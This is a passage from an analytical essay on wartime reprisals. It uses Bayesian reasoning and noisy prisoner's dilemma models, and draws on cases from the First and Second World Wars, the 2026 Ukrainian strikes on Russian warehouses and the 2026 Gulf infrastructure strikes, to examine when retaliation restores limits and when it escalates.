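The answer depends on what goods were inside each building and where those goods were going. According to Just Security's analysis, a warehouse full of electronic parts stays civilian if the army might buy them but has not. It becomes a military objective if that particular warehouse regularly supplies parts to military users, regardless of what the company's other warehouses hold. The hour of the attack is also ambiguous. The drones killed people working a night shift, but an attacker who wanted to spare civilians might also have chosen the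 night, when fewer of them would be there.

The public evidence does not settle whether the warehouses supplied the Russian army. The Kremlin denied that they did. Litvinova (2026), in *Ukraine's drone strikes on Russia's Amazon rival's warehouses hit military supply chain*, reports that the Associated Press searched the retailer's website and found body armour, helmets and radios, some of them advertised as tested in the war. This proves that soldiers could shop there, as anybody could, but not that the warehouses were part of a military supply line. A shortage at the front would be better evidence. Tsybulska (2026), in *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?*, an opinion piece defending the strikes, quotes a Ukrainian drone commander, who is not an independent source, as saying that Russian forces began rationing cameras, propellers and batteries afterwards.

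Ukraine made its motive harder to judge by giving more than one explanation for the strikes. According to LBC's *At least 'eight dead and 62 injured' after Ukrainian drones strike* (2026), Zelensky also described them as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities and civilian infrastructure. Mediazona's *Berries out of the fire* (2026) cites a senior Ukrainian official who called them retaliation for attacks on Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private postal company. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I, so neither may attack a civilian warehouse in reprisal. The explanations also imply different ways for Russia to end the strikes. It could move the drone parts if those were the target, but it would have to stop attacking Nova Poshta if Ukraine was retaliating for those attacks.

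By early November Ukraine had hit dozens of warehouses belonging to Wildberries and its rival Ozon. The Straits Times' *Ukraine drone strike sets fire to hub of e-retailer Ozon* gives the purpose as disrupting Russia's economy as well as its war effort. A campaign of that size is harder to explain by drone parts alone, though the later strikes don't show what the first two buildings contained. Russian forces had been hitting Nova Poshta for years, so the campaign did not end a limit that Russia had been keeping.

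### How much one report proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an explanation is true, given new evidence. It combines how likely the explanation was beforehand with how often the evidence would appear if the explanation were true and if it were false.

Suppose that in any week there is a 1% chance that the enemy has deliberately abandoned a limit. If it has, our observers report a violation 90% of the time. If it has not, a stray bomb, a rumour or something else still produces a report 4% of the time. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others. Over 10,000 such weeks we would expect:

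| | Enemy has abandoned the limit | Enemy has not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Weeks with a report | 90 | 396 | 486 |
| Weeks with two independent reports | 81 | about 16 | about 97 |

Of the 486 weeks with a report, only 90 are weeks of deliberate abandonment. One report therefore makes abandonment about 18.5% likely:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.04) ≈ 0.185

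Most of the observers' alarms are false, even though the observers are fairly good, because weeks in which a false alarm can happen outnumber weeks in which a true one can by 99 to 1. If the chance of abandonment had started at 10% rather than 1%, the same report would raise it to 71%. Two officers can therefore reason correctly from the same crater and disagree because they began with different opinions of the enemy.

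Whether an 18.5% chance that the enemy has abandoned the limit justifies retaliation depends on how bad each mistake would be. The odds against abandonment are 4.4 to 1, so retaliation makes sense only if ignoring a real abandonment would be more than 4.4 times as bad as punishing an enemy that had not abandoned the limit. A second, independent report raises the chance of abandonment to about 84%. Holding back then makes sense only if wrongful punishment would be more than about five times as bad as a missed abandonment.

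The second report has this effect only if its errors are independent of those in the first. Three days after the first warehouse strikes, the UN (2026) told journalists in Geneva that, according to the Russian authorities, eight civilians had been killed and 86 injured. A reader who had already seen the Russian figures still had only one independent report. A second report that merely repeats the first would appear whether or not the first was true, so the probability stays at 18.5%.

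Partial dependence is more common and harder to notice. Suppose two observers use separate equipment, but half of the false appearances have a cause that would fool both. After one false report, the chance of a second is 52% instead of 4%. Two reports make abandonment only about 28% likely.

A stray bomb is the extreme example of a shared cause. A thousand eyewitness accounts, a satellite image and a seismograph reading may all confirm that a bomb hit the town, which rules out a false report, but they can't show whether anybody meant it to. Evidence about intention has to come from other sources, such as intercepted orders, the flight path or the enemy's treatment of the crew. At the same briefing, the head of the UN's monitoring mission in Ukraine said that it was not always possible to establish the intended target.

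### How one error repeats

The usual model for what happens next is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate, which here means keeping the limit, or to defect, which means breaking it. Their scores are:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

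In a single round, each side does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side breaks it. But if both break it, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by keeping it. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, because a breach now can lead the other side to abandon restraint later. Tit-for-tat, a simple strategy built on this idea, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last observed move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation famous, but in those tournaments every move came out as intended and every player saw it correctly.

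Noise removes that guarantee. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, define noise as the chance that a player carries out the opposite of the move it chose, as when a crew bombs the wrong town. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) instead models errors of observation, in which each player receives only a private signal that the other's move was good or bad. Both sides can therefore keep the limit in a round, yet B may see a breach where A sees none, and A cannot know what B saw. The calculations below use errors of observation, with probability e that a side misreads the other's move in any one round.

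Suppose two sides play tit-for-tat and B misreads A once, in round 3:

| Round | A | B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | keeps | keeps | Each copies the other |
| 3 | keeps | keeps | B mistakes A's restraint for a breach |
| 4 | keeps | **breaks** | B answers the breach it thinks it saw |
| 5 | **breaks** | keeps | A answers round 4, while B copies A's restraint in that round |
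| 6 | keeps | **breaks** | B answers round 5, while A copies B's restraint |
| 7 | **breaks** | keeps | The same as round 5 |

Misreading a single round sets off retaliation that continues indefinitely. Both sides sincerely believe the other broke the restraint first, B in round 3 and A in round 4. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

*Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that this alternation lasts until the next error. That error is as likely to make things worse as to repair them. After round 7, A is due to keep the limit and B to break it. If B misreads A's last breach as restraint, both keep the limit and the retaliation ends. If A misreads B's restraint as a breach, both break the limit and go on copying each other's breaches until another error.

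The average effect over many rounds follows from one line of algebra. Let c be the probability that a side cooperates in a given round. In the next round its opponent cooperates if it saw cooperation correctly, which has probability c(1 − e), or if it mistook a breach for cooperation, which has probability (1 − c)e. Together these come to:

next c = e + (1 − 2e)c

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

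next c − ½ = (1 − 2e)(c − ½)

So the distance between c and one half shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, in every round. Both sides start with certain cooperation, when c is 1 and the distance is one half. After n rounds:

c = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With an error rate of 1%, each side's chance of cooperating after 50 rounds is (1 + 0.98^50)/2, or about 68%. The chance that both do is about 47%. As n grows, (1 − 2e)^n falls towards zero, so c falls towards one half. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, also reports this drop from full cooperation to 50% when tit-for-tat meets itself with slight noise. Better observation only delays the drop. With one error in a thousand, each side's chance of cooperating is still 95% after 50 rounds but falls to 57% after a thousand. In the long run, the two sides spend a quarter of their time in each box of the score table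 and average 2.25 points a round.

Grim trigger is even less forgiving, because it cooperates until it observes one defection and then defects for good. Two sides playing it keep the limit only while neither misreads the other. The chance that neither does is (1 − e)² in each round and (1 − e)^(2n) over n rounds. For an error rate of 1% and 50 rounds, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After the first misreading, both sides soon settle at 1 point a round, and no later error can restore the limit. On paper, the reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol come close to this strategy.

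### Forgiveness and its price

Generous tit-for-tat lets some observed defections pass unanswered, with a fixed probability. Suppose it forgives one in three. After a misreading, the side that made it retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, the other side answers with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of breaches from one misreading is:

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2

When one move in every 100 is misread and each misreading leads to two breaches, about 2 moves in 100 are breaches, so cooperation stays near 98% however long the game lasts. If the errors are in execution instead, cooperation is about 97%, because the mistaken moves are themselves breaches.

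Forgiveness also lowers the price of breaking the limit on purpose. An enemy that breaks it once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then returns to the limit and accepts the answer, it loses 3 points in the next round whenever that answer comes. When the forgiving side lets a share g of breaches pass, the expected loss is 3(1 − g). Breaking the limit pays when:

2 > 3(1 − g), that is, when g is more than 1/3

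With these scores, a side can therefore forgive at most one breach in three before a calculating enemy starts breaking the limit occasionally. An enemy that breaks it in every round averages 5g + (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, points, which is more than the 3 points from cooperation only when g is more than 1/2. The table compares several levels of forgiveness. The second column assumes that both sides are equally generous and that 1% of observations are wrong. The last two columns ignore noise.

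| Share of breaches forgiven | Long-run cooperation | Enemy's net gain from one breach | Enemy's average if it always breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 3 | 98% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | +0.5 | 3 |

Forgiving a small share of breaches brings most of the benefit. Forgiving one in ten raises cooperation from 50% to 92%, and the enemy still clearly loses by breaking the limit. Forgiving one in three adds only six more points and removes the whole margin of deterrence. At that rate the enemy even gains a little from a deliberate breach, because noise slightly weakens the link between a breach and its punishment. A government that can only guess at its enemy's gains should probably forgive well under a third of breaches.

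Instead of forgiving at random, a government could follow a fixed rule, such as ignoring the first apparent violation and answering the second, which game theorists call tit-for-two-tats. This fits the Bayes example well, since one report left abandonment unlikely and two independent ones made it probable. But an enemy that knows the rule can break the limit every other round without ever facing an answer, so it scores 5 and 3 in turn, or 4 on average. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) says that generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem through randomness, because the enemy never knows which violation will go unanswered. In practice, a government may get some of the same effect by keeping its threshold secret, but it then gives up the clarity that helps the enemy stay within the limit.

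Forgiveness also hurts the forgiving side if the enemy has abandoned the limit for good. Each time the forgiving side holds back, it gets 0 instead of 1 and its enemy gets 5 instead of 1. Generous tit-for-tat keeps holding back in one round out of three indefinitely, because it depends only on the last move. A government could instead apply Bayes' rule to the whole record and stop forgiving once it had strong evidence that the enemy had abandoned the limit.

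### Accepting punishment for one's own error

Contrite tit-for-tat puts part of the burden on the side that made the mistake. Each side starts in good standing. It loses that standing if it breaks the limit without justification, and regains it by keeping the limit in a later round. A side is justified in breaking the limit only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not. A contrite player retaliates when justified and otherwise keeps the limit.

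Suppose A wants to keep the limit in round 3, but one of its crews bombs the wrong town. A loses its good standing. In round 4, B justifiably retaliates, while A keeps the limit and accepts the retaliation. This restores A's good standing, and both sides cooperate in round 5. Each side scores 5 points over rounds 3 and 4 instead of 6, and the mistake does not start an echo of retaliation.

Contrition works much like the legal bar on counter-reprisals, and it works even if B does not believe A's explanation. If A attacked on purpose and then claimed that its crew had got lost, it would still have to accept the punishment, and at these scores it would gain 5 points but give up 6.

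The strategy requires both sides to know a good deal. A has to find out that its own crew erred before it responds to B's retaliation. B has to see the breach and recognise A's restraint in the next round as acceptance of the punishment. Both have to agree on who is in good standing, which requires public information that the two sides in a war seldom share. A contrite German government in 1940 would have had to treat the first raid on Berlin as a fair answer to its own crews' error, though Britain had not said what the raid was for.

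Contrition does not work against errors of observation. If A kept the limit in round 3 but B thought A had broken it, A has nothing to be contrite about. B retaliates, believing it is justified, A responds to what it sees as an unprovoked attack, and the sides take turns retaliating as they do under ordinary tit-for-tat. Generosity still works because it does not depend on anyone knowing who made the mistake.

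Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested these remedies against the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second tournament, with a noise level of 1%. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well. Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move after a poor score, did badly. They concluded that generosity is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have. Their noise consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, the kind contrition is designed for, so the result is of little use to a side whose main problem is unreliable reports. A tournament ranking also depends on which strategies entered, so it may not hold against the particular enemy a belligerent faces.

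### Where war departs from the game

The two sides in a war rarely have equal stakes. In Morrow's model of war between states, one side may gain from violations that the other would not commit even if they went unpunished. The more the enemy stands to gain from a breach, the less forgiveness it can be shown without making breaches profitable. If a lone breach were worth 6 points to the enemy instead of 5, the enemy would gain 3 and risk losing 3, so any forgiveness would make breaches profitable. Above 6, even strict tit-for-tat would fail to deter them. Morrow also finds that a side is more inclined to commit violations the closer it is to victory, because each further battle is then worth more to it. A level of forgiveness that was safe early in the war may therefore encourage violations near the end.

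The threat of losing future cooperation also deters less when the war may end soon. Let w be the chance that another round follows. A side then gains from a lone breach when 2 > 3w(1 − g). With no forgiveness, the enemy is deterred as long as w is above 67%. With one breach in ten forgiven, w has to be above 74%, and with one in three forgiven, the war would have to be certain to continue. So forgiveness suits a war in which both sides expect many more rounds. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before as well.

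The game also treats each side as a single player, whereas Morrow's battlefield model pairs soldiers from two armies, who differ in how reluctant they are to commit violations. Nobody retaliates later, so only what a soldier expects from his opponent matters. If each soldier loses 1 point when both violate and 1.2 when only his opponent does, and the temptation to violate is worth 0.2, Morrow's equations have three solutions. About 28% of soldiers violate in one, 72% in another and all of them in the third, although the soldiers and their incentives are the same in each. Many who would prefer to honour the rule break it to protect themselves once they expect the other side to break it. A false report that changes what soldiers expect could therefore do lasting damage even if both governments investigate it and decide not to retaliate.

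Every round of the prisoner's dilemma starts with the same two players and the same four scores, so a strategy's average score over 50 rounds is a fair measure of how well it does. In war, however, a burnt city cannot be spared in the next round, and a side that has lost its bombers cannot retaliate in kind. If a single attack could destroy the other side's means of reply, that side may not survive to receive a second report. The attacker could not undo a mistaken strike of that size by accepting punishment afterwards.

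## When retaliation restores a limit and when it destroys others

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation preserves a limit by removing the gain from breaching it. Morrow tested whether this happens in real wars. His draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University, cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and contain the best statistical case that retaliation works.

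### Morrow's record of twentieth-century wars

Morrow splits each war into pairs of enemies and judges each side's conduct separately, so French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case and German treatment of French prisoners is another. His main analysis covers eight subjects: gas and germ weapons, ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. He also covers a ninth, the declaration of war, but leaves it out of the main analysis because it happens only once.

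Morrow and his assistants scored each side's violations by severity and frequency, then sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Among the 947 cases with usable evidence, compliance was full in 41%, high in 32%, low in 21% and effectively absent in 6%. Where they found nothing about one side, they assumed an ordinary level of misconduct. The main patterns held when he dropped those cases.

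Enemies had the same level of compliance in more than half of the comparisons and were at most one level apart in over 90%. Morrow estimates that once one side had committed its first violation on a subject, the other had an almost five in six chance of committing its own within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. He cautions that this timing does not prove retaliation. When two armies first meet, both get their first chance to shoot prisoners at about the same time, so some of the speed may come from opportunity.

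Reciprocity was strongest where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Their responses to each other's conduct were 28% to 162% stronger than in other pairings, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Compliance was worst where only one side had ratified. Ratification made democracies more restrained even when the enemy had not ratified, but it made little difference to other governments unless the enemy had ratified too.

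This does not show that signing a treaty changes a government. In Morrow's theory, ratification works largely as a signal, because governments that intend to break a rule tend not to accept it. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book that grew out of the drafts, Chilton points out that ratification stops being informative once every state has ratified. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 have 196 parties, so we can now infer very little about a state's plans from its ratification.

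Chilton illustrates the theory with German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War, but this is a poor example of reciprocity. About 4% of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, more than three million men. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. However, in July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, and Germany did not take up the offer. The German leadership had planned a war of annihilation in the east, and a Soviet signature would hardly have changed that plan.

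Morrow also found that first violations tend to come early. The daily risk fell by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its starting value within a year. He argues that a government that expects to gain from breaking a rule has no reason to wait. Retaliation comes too late to deter such a government, and only a threat that it believed before the war could have deterred it. The model also implied that the winning side is more likely to commit a first violation that comes late, but the violator was not clearly winning in any of the nine serious late cases, and in five the fighting was about even.

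Noise, meaning violations that soldiers commit without orders, explains much of the difference in compliance between subjects. Compliance was best for gas and worst for civilians. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it, whereas any armed man can rob or kill a civilian. Bombing and conduct at sea fell in between, because a pilot or a ship's captain has to decide to commit the violation. The enemy can be fairly confident that a gas attack was policy, but it cannot tell whether a government ordered a family's murder or soldiers acted on their own. Morrow adds that civilians can rarely hit back, which would produce the same ranking even without noise.

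The figures probably understate what retaliation achieves. When the threat of it works, both sides comply, and the record looks the same as if neither had wanted to break the rule. Unilateral restraint is evidently rare. Morrow found only seven cases in which a side that could have responded to frequent major violations chose not to, and all seven concerned the wounded.

### Two disputes over prisoners

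Prisoners had long been the obvious targets for reprisals, and two disputes from the Second World War show what happened when governments still targeted them.

The first case began at Dieppe in August 1942, when German troops captured an Allied order to tie prisoners' hands. In October, British commandos raiding the Channel Island of Sark tied up several Germans, some of whom died when they tried to escape. Germany then began chaining prisoners, mostly Canadians taken at Dieppe, which Churchill condemned in Parliament. Britain had an equal number of German prisoners handcuffed, many of them in Canada, and Germany responded by tripling the number it chained. At Bowmanville, Ontario, German officers barricaded themselves in and fought the guards rather than be handcuffed.

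Britain and the Commonwealth could not handcuff as many prisoners as Germany could, because Germany held more of their men than they held Germans. In December 1942, after a Swiss appeal, Britain and Canada took off their prisoners' handcuffs without waiting for Germany to do the same. German guards kept up the practice, but with less and less conviction. In some camps they left the chains in a box and the prisoners put them on for inspections. Germany quietly ended the practice in November 1943.

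Retaliation in kind escalated the dispute, which ended through mediation and a unilateral step by one of the governments. The British reply may still have had some value as a warning against worse treatment. Neither government went on from chaining prisoners to killing them, and both could see, without needing it in writing, that their own men would have been killed next.

The other dispute did end in killing. In the summer of 1944 the Germans regarded members of the French Forces of the Interior, the army of the Resistance, as bandits and were shooting those they captured. After 80 such executions the French announced that they would shoot 80 German prisoners. The International Committee of the Red Cross won a delay of six days and asked Germany to treat the fighters as prisoners of war. Germany did not answer, and at the beginning of September the French shot 80 Germans in and near Annecy,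 in the Alps. The convention of 1929 forbade reprisals against prisoners of war, whatever Germany had done.

The German retreat is a better explanation for the end of the executions than the deaths at Annecy, though lawyers who defend reprisals have cited Annecy as a success on the ground that the Germans executed no more captured members of the force. The German army was leaving most of France that fortnight and had fewer captives to shoot. Where it stayed, the killing continued. On 27 September German troops near Belfort shot 39 men from the village of Étobon for its part in the Resistance.

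On paper, the French threat was much better designed than the other. The French named the breach, matched the number of victims, gave a warning and told the enemy how to prevent the reprisal. The weakness was that the enemy's collapsing command either did not get the message or did not care.

### What the enemy has to believe

Just Security's *Reprisals and the Paradox of Trust*, published during the war with Iran in April 2026, treats retaliation of this kind as a message in three parts, all of which the enemy has to believe:

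1. You did X.
2. Because you did X, I am doing Y.
3. I will stop doing Y if you stop doing X.

If retaliation is meant to work through public opinion, the fourth requirement is that the enemy's public also receives and believes the message and can influence its leaders during the war. The article uses "reprisal" for any coercive answer, lawful or not, and notes that none of the parties in the Iran war claimed to be enforcing the law.

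The article argues that enemies who distrust each other will reject all three parts. Washington presented the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as X. Tehran saw the closure as an answer to the earlier American and Israeli attack, so it did not accept that the American strikes were a response. Tehran could also doubt the second part, since the United States and Israel had given several different aims for the war. If it believed they meant to destroy the regime whatever it did, the third part gave it no reason to comply. Israel had matching reasons to disbelieve Iran. The article concludes that parties with enough trust to make reprisals work would probably not be fighting such a war.

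This goes too far in one respect, because the enemy does not need to accept the accusation in the first part. Britain could have denied every German charge about Sark and still understood which practice Germany wanted it to give up. The third part does not require trust in general, only a belief that this particular harm will stop when this particular conduct does. A government can believe that about an enemy it detests. But the third part is indispensable, and a government that regards the war as a fight for its own survival has the least reason to believe it.

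### Gas, power and water in the Gulf, 2026

The strikes on energy and water in the Gulf are a hard test of the argument. On 18 March Israeli aircraft bombed South Pars, Iran's share of the world's largest gas field, and damaged installations that handled about 12% of the country's gas output. Within hours Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies gas from its side of the field. An Iranian missile also struck the oil refinery at Haifa in Israel.

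Iran appeared to reply in kind to the raid on South Pars by attacking gas facilities, but most of the damage fell on Qatar, which had not attacked Iran and had condemned the raid. There was also no intact limit to defend, because an Iranian drone attack had already stopped production at Ras Laffan on 2 March and Israel had bombed fuel depots in and around Tehran on 7 March. The clearest sign of restraint came from the United States, which bombed military targets on Kharg Island on 13 March but left the island's oil installations alone.

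Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then announced that Iran had used only a fraction of its power in the reply, out of respect for requests to de-escalate. Gamereactor's *Iran warns of "zero restraint" if energy sites are hit again* quotes him as promising "ZERO restraint if our infrastructures are struck again". This threat has serious gaps as a conditional limit because it does not define infrastructure, sets no cap, and does not say how the limit could be restored after a breach. It is also hard to carry out twice, since a government that has used everything has nothing left to threaten with. Dawn's *Iran FM reiterates warning there will be 'zero restraint' if infrastructure attacked* reports that Araghchi later repeated the warning and cited intelligence about Israeli plans.

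Donald Trump also offered something like a conditional limit after South Pars. He ruled out further strikes on Iranian energy sites, but threatened to blow up the whole field if Iran attacked Qatar again. Within days he undid that assurance by giving Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or lose its power plants, a threat whose legality lawyers disputed. Iran's energy sites were now at risk over shipping, even if it spared Qatar's.

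Iran answered this ultimatum by extending the dispute to another kind of target. According to Daily Pakistan's *Iran threatens attacks on Middle East Water supplies*, Iran's military command threatened the region's energy networks, information technology and desalination plants, which make seawater drinkable. Trump postponed the strikes, and a further deadline in April ended in a ceasefire. Iran's threat may have helped prevent an attack on its power plants. Oil prices and the talks that Trump mentioned could also explain the delay, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

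Around the time the ceasefire was announced, on 8 April, unidentified aircraft bombed an Iranian refinery on Lavan Island. Press reports later said the United Arab Emirates had carried out the raid in retaliation for weeks of Iranian attacks. The Emirates have never acknowledged it. If the reports are right, the Emirates punished Iran without telling it who was responsible or what would make the punishment stop, and Iran could easily have taken the raid for an American or Israeli breach of the ceasefire.

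On 27 June an American official announced that the United States and Iran would halt attacks and resume negotiations, according to Iran Herald's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The halt lasted less than two weeks. By 10 July, Naharnet's *Iran will respond against Israel if infrastructure attacked* (2026) reported new exchanges of fire and an Iranian warning that Iran would retaliate against Israel for any attack on infrastructure, whoever carried it out.

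A week later Iran attacked Kuwait. Kuwait's electricity ministry reported fire and damage at a power and desalination plant, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an American base, its radar and its rocket launchers (Altawell, 2026, *Kuwait says Iranian attack damages power, desalination plant*). By 21 July, Kuwait had reported attacks on such plants for four days running (Ozimek, 2026, *Iran strikes Kuwait desalination plants*). Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination.

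The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attacks Kuwait oil and water plants to pressure US* interprets the attacks as a "calibrated signal" to Washington after strikes on Iranian infrastructure. If so, neither government acknowledged its part in the exchange. The American command described its July strikes as attacks on command centres, air defences and launch sites, meant to protect shipping, and Iran described its own as attacks on American forces. Newspapers had to guess the first two parts of the message, "you did X" and "so I am doing Y".

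Four days of hits on the same kind of plant are unlikely to have been accidental, especially since Iranian weapons were generally accurate. A Reuters investigation published in October and carried by MarineLink as *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026) counted at least 135 attacks by Iran and its allies on at least 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf since the war began. Many hit small but vital equipment, such as two of the units that cool gas at Ras Laffan. Gulf governments usually blamed falling debris from missiles they had shot down. That could explain some incidents, but debris does not often hit such small targets.

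The main exchanges compare as follows:

| Breach or threat | Answer | In kind? | What happened to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs South Pars, 18 March | Iran hits Ras Laffan and the Haifa refinery | Yes, but mostly against Qatar | Trump rules out more energy strikes, then threatens power plants within days |
| The United States threatens power plants, March | Iran threatens desalination plants | No, water for electricity | Strikes postponed; ceasefire in April |
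| Iran attacks the Emirates, from February | The Emirates reportedly bomb the Lavan refinery, 8 April | Roughly | The war resumed, and a new halt in June lasted under two weeks |
| Strikes on Iranian infrastructure, July | Iran hits Kuwaiti oil, power and water plants | Partly, and against a third country | Major fighting ended during the summer; smaller attacks continued |

The lull since the summer comes closest to a lasting pause, but it did not restore the limit. CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site* reported in mid-November that attacks on Gulf states had become far less frequent, although Iran had just launched two drones at Bahrain. In October, attackers struck an airport in Saudi Arabia on four days in one week. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* describes American strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island, an Iranian attack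 on an Omani island and a record number of attacks on ships in October.

The *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* of 30 November lists 17 attacks on shipping in the first 25 days of that month. Negotiations were deadlocked, and Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, was threatening to add another kind of target, American-owned data centres, if the United States struck again.

Trump promised in November to refrain from further strikes, after his party had lost the midterm elections, a defeat he partly blamed on the war. Iran's attacks had helped make the war expensive, so they may have worked as pressure on a tired opponent. But nobody agreed to spare power stations or water plants in return. That fits both the Just Security argument and a simpler one, that both sides found these targets too useful to give up. If so, even perfect trust would not have saved them.

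### How equal replies grow

Nobody can tell exactly how much damage at Ras Laffan would equal a given amount at South Pars. Each side knows its own deaths and repair costs in detail but has only satellite pictures of what it did to the enemy. Two governments can therefore each intend an equal reply and still do more damage than they suffered.

Suppose that each side counts the harm it suffers in full but only five-sixths of the harm it inflicts. To deliver what it regards as an equal reply, it has to inflict 1.2 times what it received. If the first attack does 100 units of damage, the replies run:

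100, 120, 144, 173, 207, 249, 299, 358, 430, 516, 619

If each reply does 20% more damage than the last, the damage after ten replies is more than six times what it was at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.19). Neither side has knowingly done more damage than it suffered, but each has what looks like proof that the enemy did. The side that did 100 units of damage believes it did 83, so when it then suffers 120, it considers the reply 44% too large.

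Shergill and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, found the same kind of growth in a laboratory. Two people took turns pressing on each other's finger through a device. The experimenters told each of them to match the force of the other's last press, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, a rate that would make it about 25 times as strong after ten turns.

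In a further test, people had to match a push from a machine, either by pressing on their own finger directly or by moving a joystick that controlled the machine. They pressed too hard when pressing directly but got the force about right with the joystick. The researchers concluded that a push feels weaker to the person who makes it because the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and turns down the sensation. This effect, rather than anger or mistrust, made people press too hard.

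The experiment shows that escalation needs no ill will on either side, only a consistent tendency to perceive harm received as greater than harm given. It tested force on fingertips rather than decisions by defence ministries, so it is not evidence about how fast wars grow. The joystick result suggests that an outside measure, such as a neutral count of damage or casualties, might help two governments match their responses more accurately, as the machine helped the volunteers.

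Replying with less than seems fair also helps. If both sides aim at 80% of what they suffered, by their own biased count, each reply is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the last, and after ten replies the damage has fallen by a third. One side can also reduce the damage alone. If the enemy keeps replying at 1.2, the damage shrinks as long as the restrained side inflicts less than five-sixths of what it actually suffered, or less than 70% by its own count. That is a lot to ask of a government under attack. The legal requirement of proportion alone would not prevent the growth in the sequence above, because each reply exceeds the last by only a fifth. The bar on counter-reprisals would stop the sequence after the first reply, but only if both sides agreed on who had started it.

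Real exchanges do not follow a smooth curve. In 1942 Germany deliberately tripled the number of prisoners it kept in chains, so misperception does not explain that escalation. Missile stocks run out, and the Gulf strikes became less frequent after the summer. In Morrow's data most enemies stayed within one level of each other, but the four-level scale is far too coarse to show a drift of 20%.

### Blockade and submarines, 1914 to 1917

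Retaliation can also spread from the limit the enemy broke to one that was still holding, but Morrow found little evidence of this. He tested whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one subject, such as prisoners, went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy on another, such as civilians. Only five of 28 pairs of subjects showed a link at a lenient statistical threshold, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. He concludes that the laws of war contain firewalls that keep violations on one subject from spreading to others.

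His method would miss the most important example, because it treats all conduct at sea as one subject. In 1914 several separate limits protected merchant shipping. A warship could stop a merchant ship and seize contraband, meaning goods for the enemy's war effort, but had to make sure the people on board were safe before sinking it. Food was contraband only if it was meant for the enemy's government or armed forces. A lawful blockade had to be enforced by ships off the enemy's coast and could not close neutral ports.

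Britain and Germany dismantled these limits in turn, and each presented its own step as an answer to the other's:

| Date | Step | Justification given | Who lost protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1914 | Britain declares the whole North Sea a military area | German minelaying in open waters | Neutral ships in the North Sea |
| February 1915 | Germany declares a war zone around the British Isles, where submarines may sink merchant ships without warning | The North Sea declaration and the stopping of food | Crews and passengers of Allied ships, and neutrals hit by mistake |
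| March 1915 | Britain stops all goods going to or from Germany, even in neutral ships and through neutral ports | The submarine campaign | Neutral traders and German civilians |
| February 1917 | Germany opens unrestricted submarine warfare, against neutral ships too | The blockade and the Allies' rejection of peace talks | All shipping in the zones |
| February 1917 | Britain makes neutral ships bound for Germany's neighbours call at an Allied port for inspection | The new submarine campaign | Neutral ships that had avoided inspection |

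Neither side could easily have replied in kind. The German surface fleet could not blockade Britain, so Germany used submarines, which had no room for the crews of the ships they sank and were easy to sink once they surfaced. Britain had few German merchant ships left to torpedo, so it tightened the blockade. Each reply broke a limit that the other side had been keeping and gave it a new and well-founded grievance. An injured party that retaliates with whatever weapon it has will tend to break more limits in this way.

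Many power stations in the Gulf are also desalination plants, as Ozimek notes. A commander who retaliates for an attack on his side's electricity by attacking the enemy's may also cut off the enemy's water, whether or not he means to.

The two navies may not have fully believed their own justifications. British planners had wanted to cut off German trade since before the war, and the German officers who pressed for the submarine campaign thought it could win the war. Calling these measures reprisals gave both sides a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. The justifications still mattered politically, because each government had to explain itself to neutral countries, above all the United States, and the enemy's latest breach was the best explanation available.

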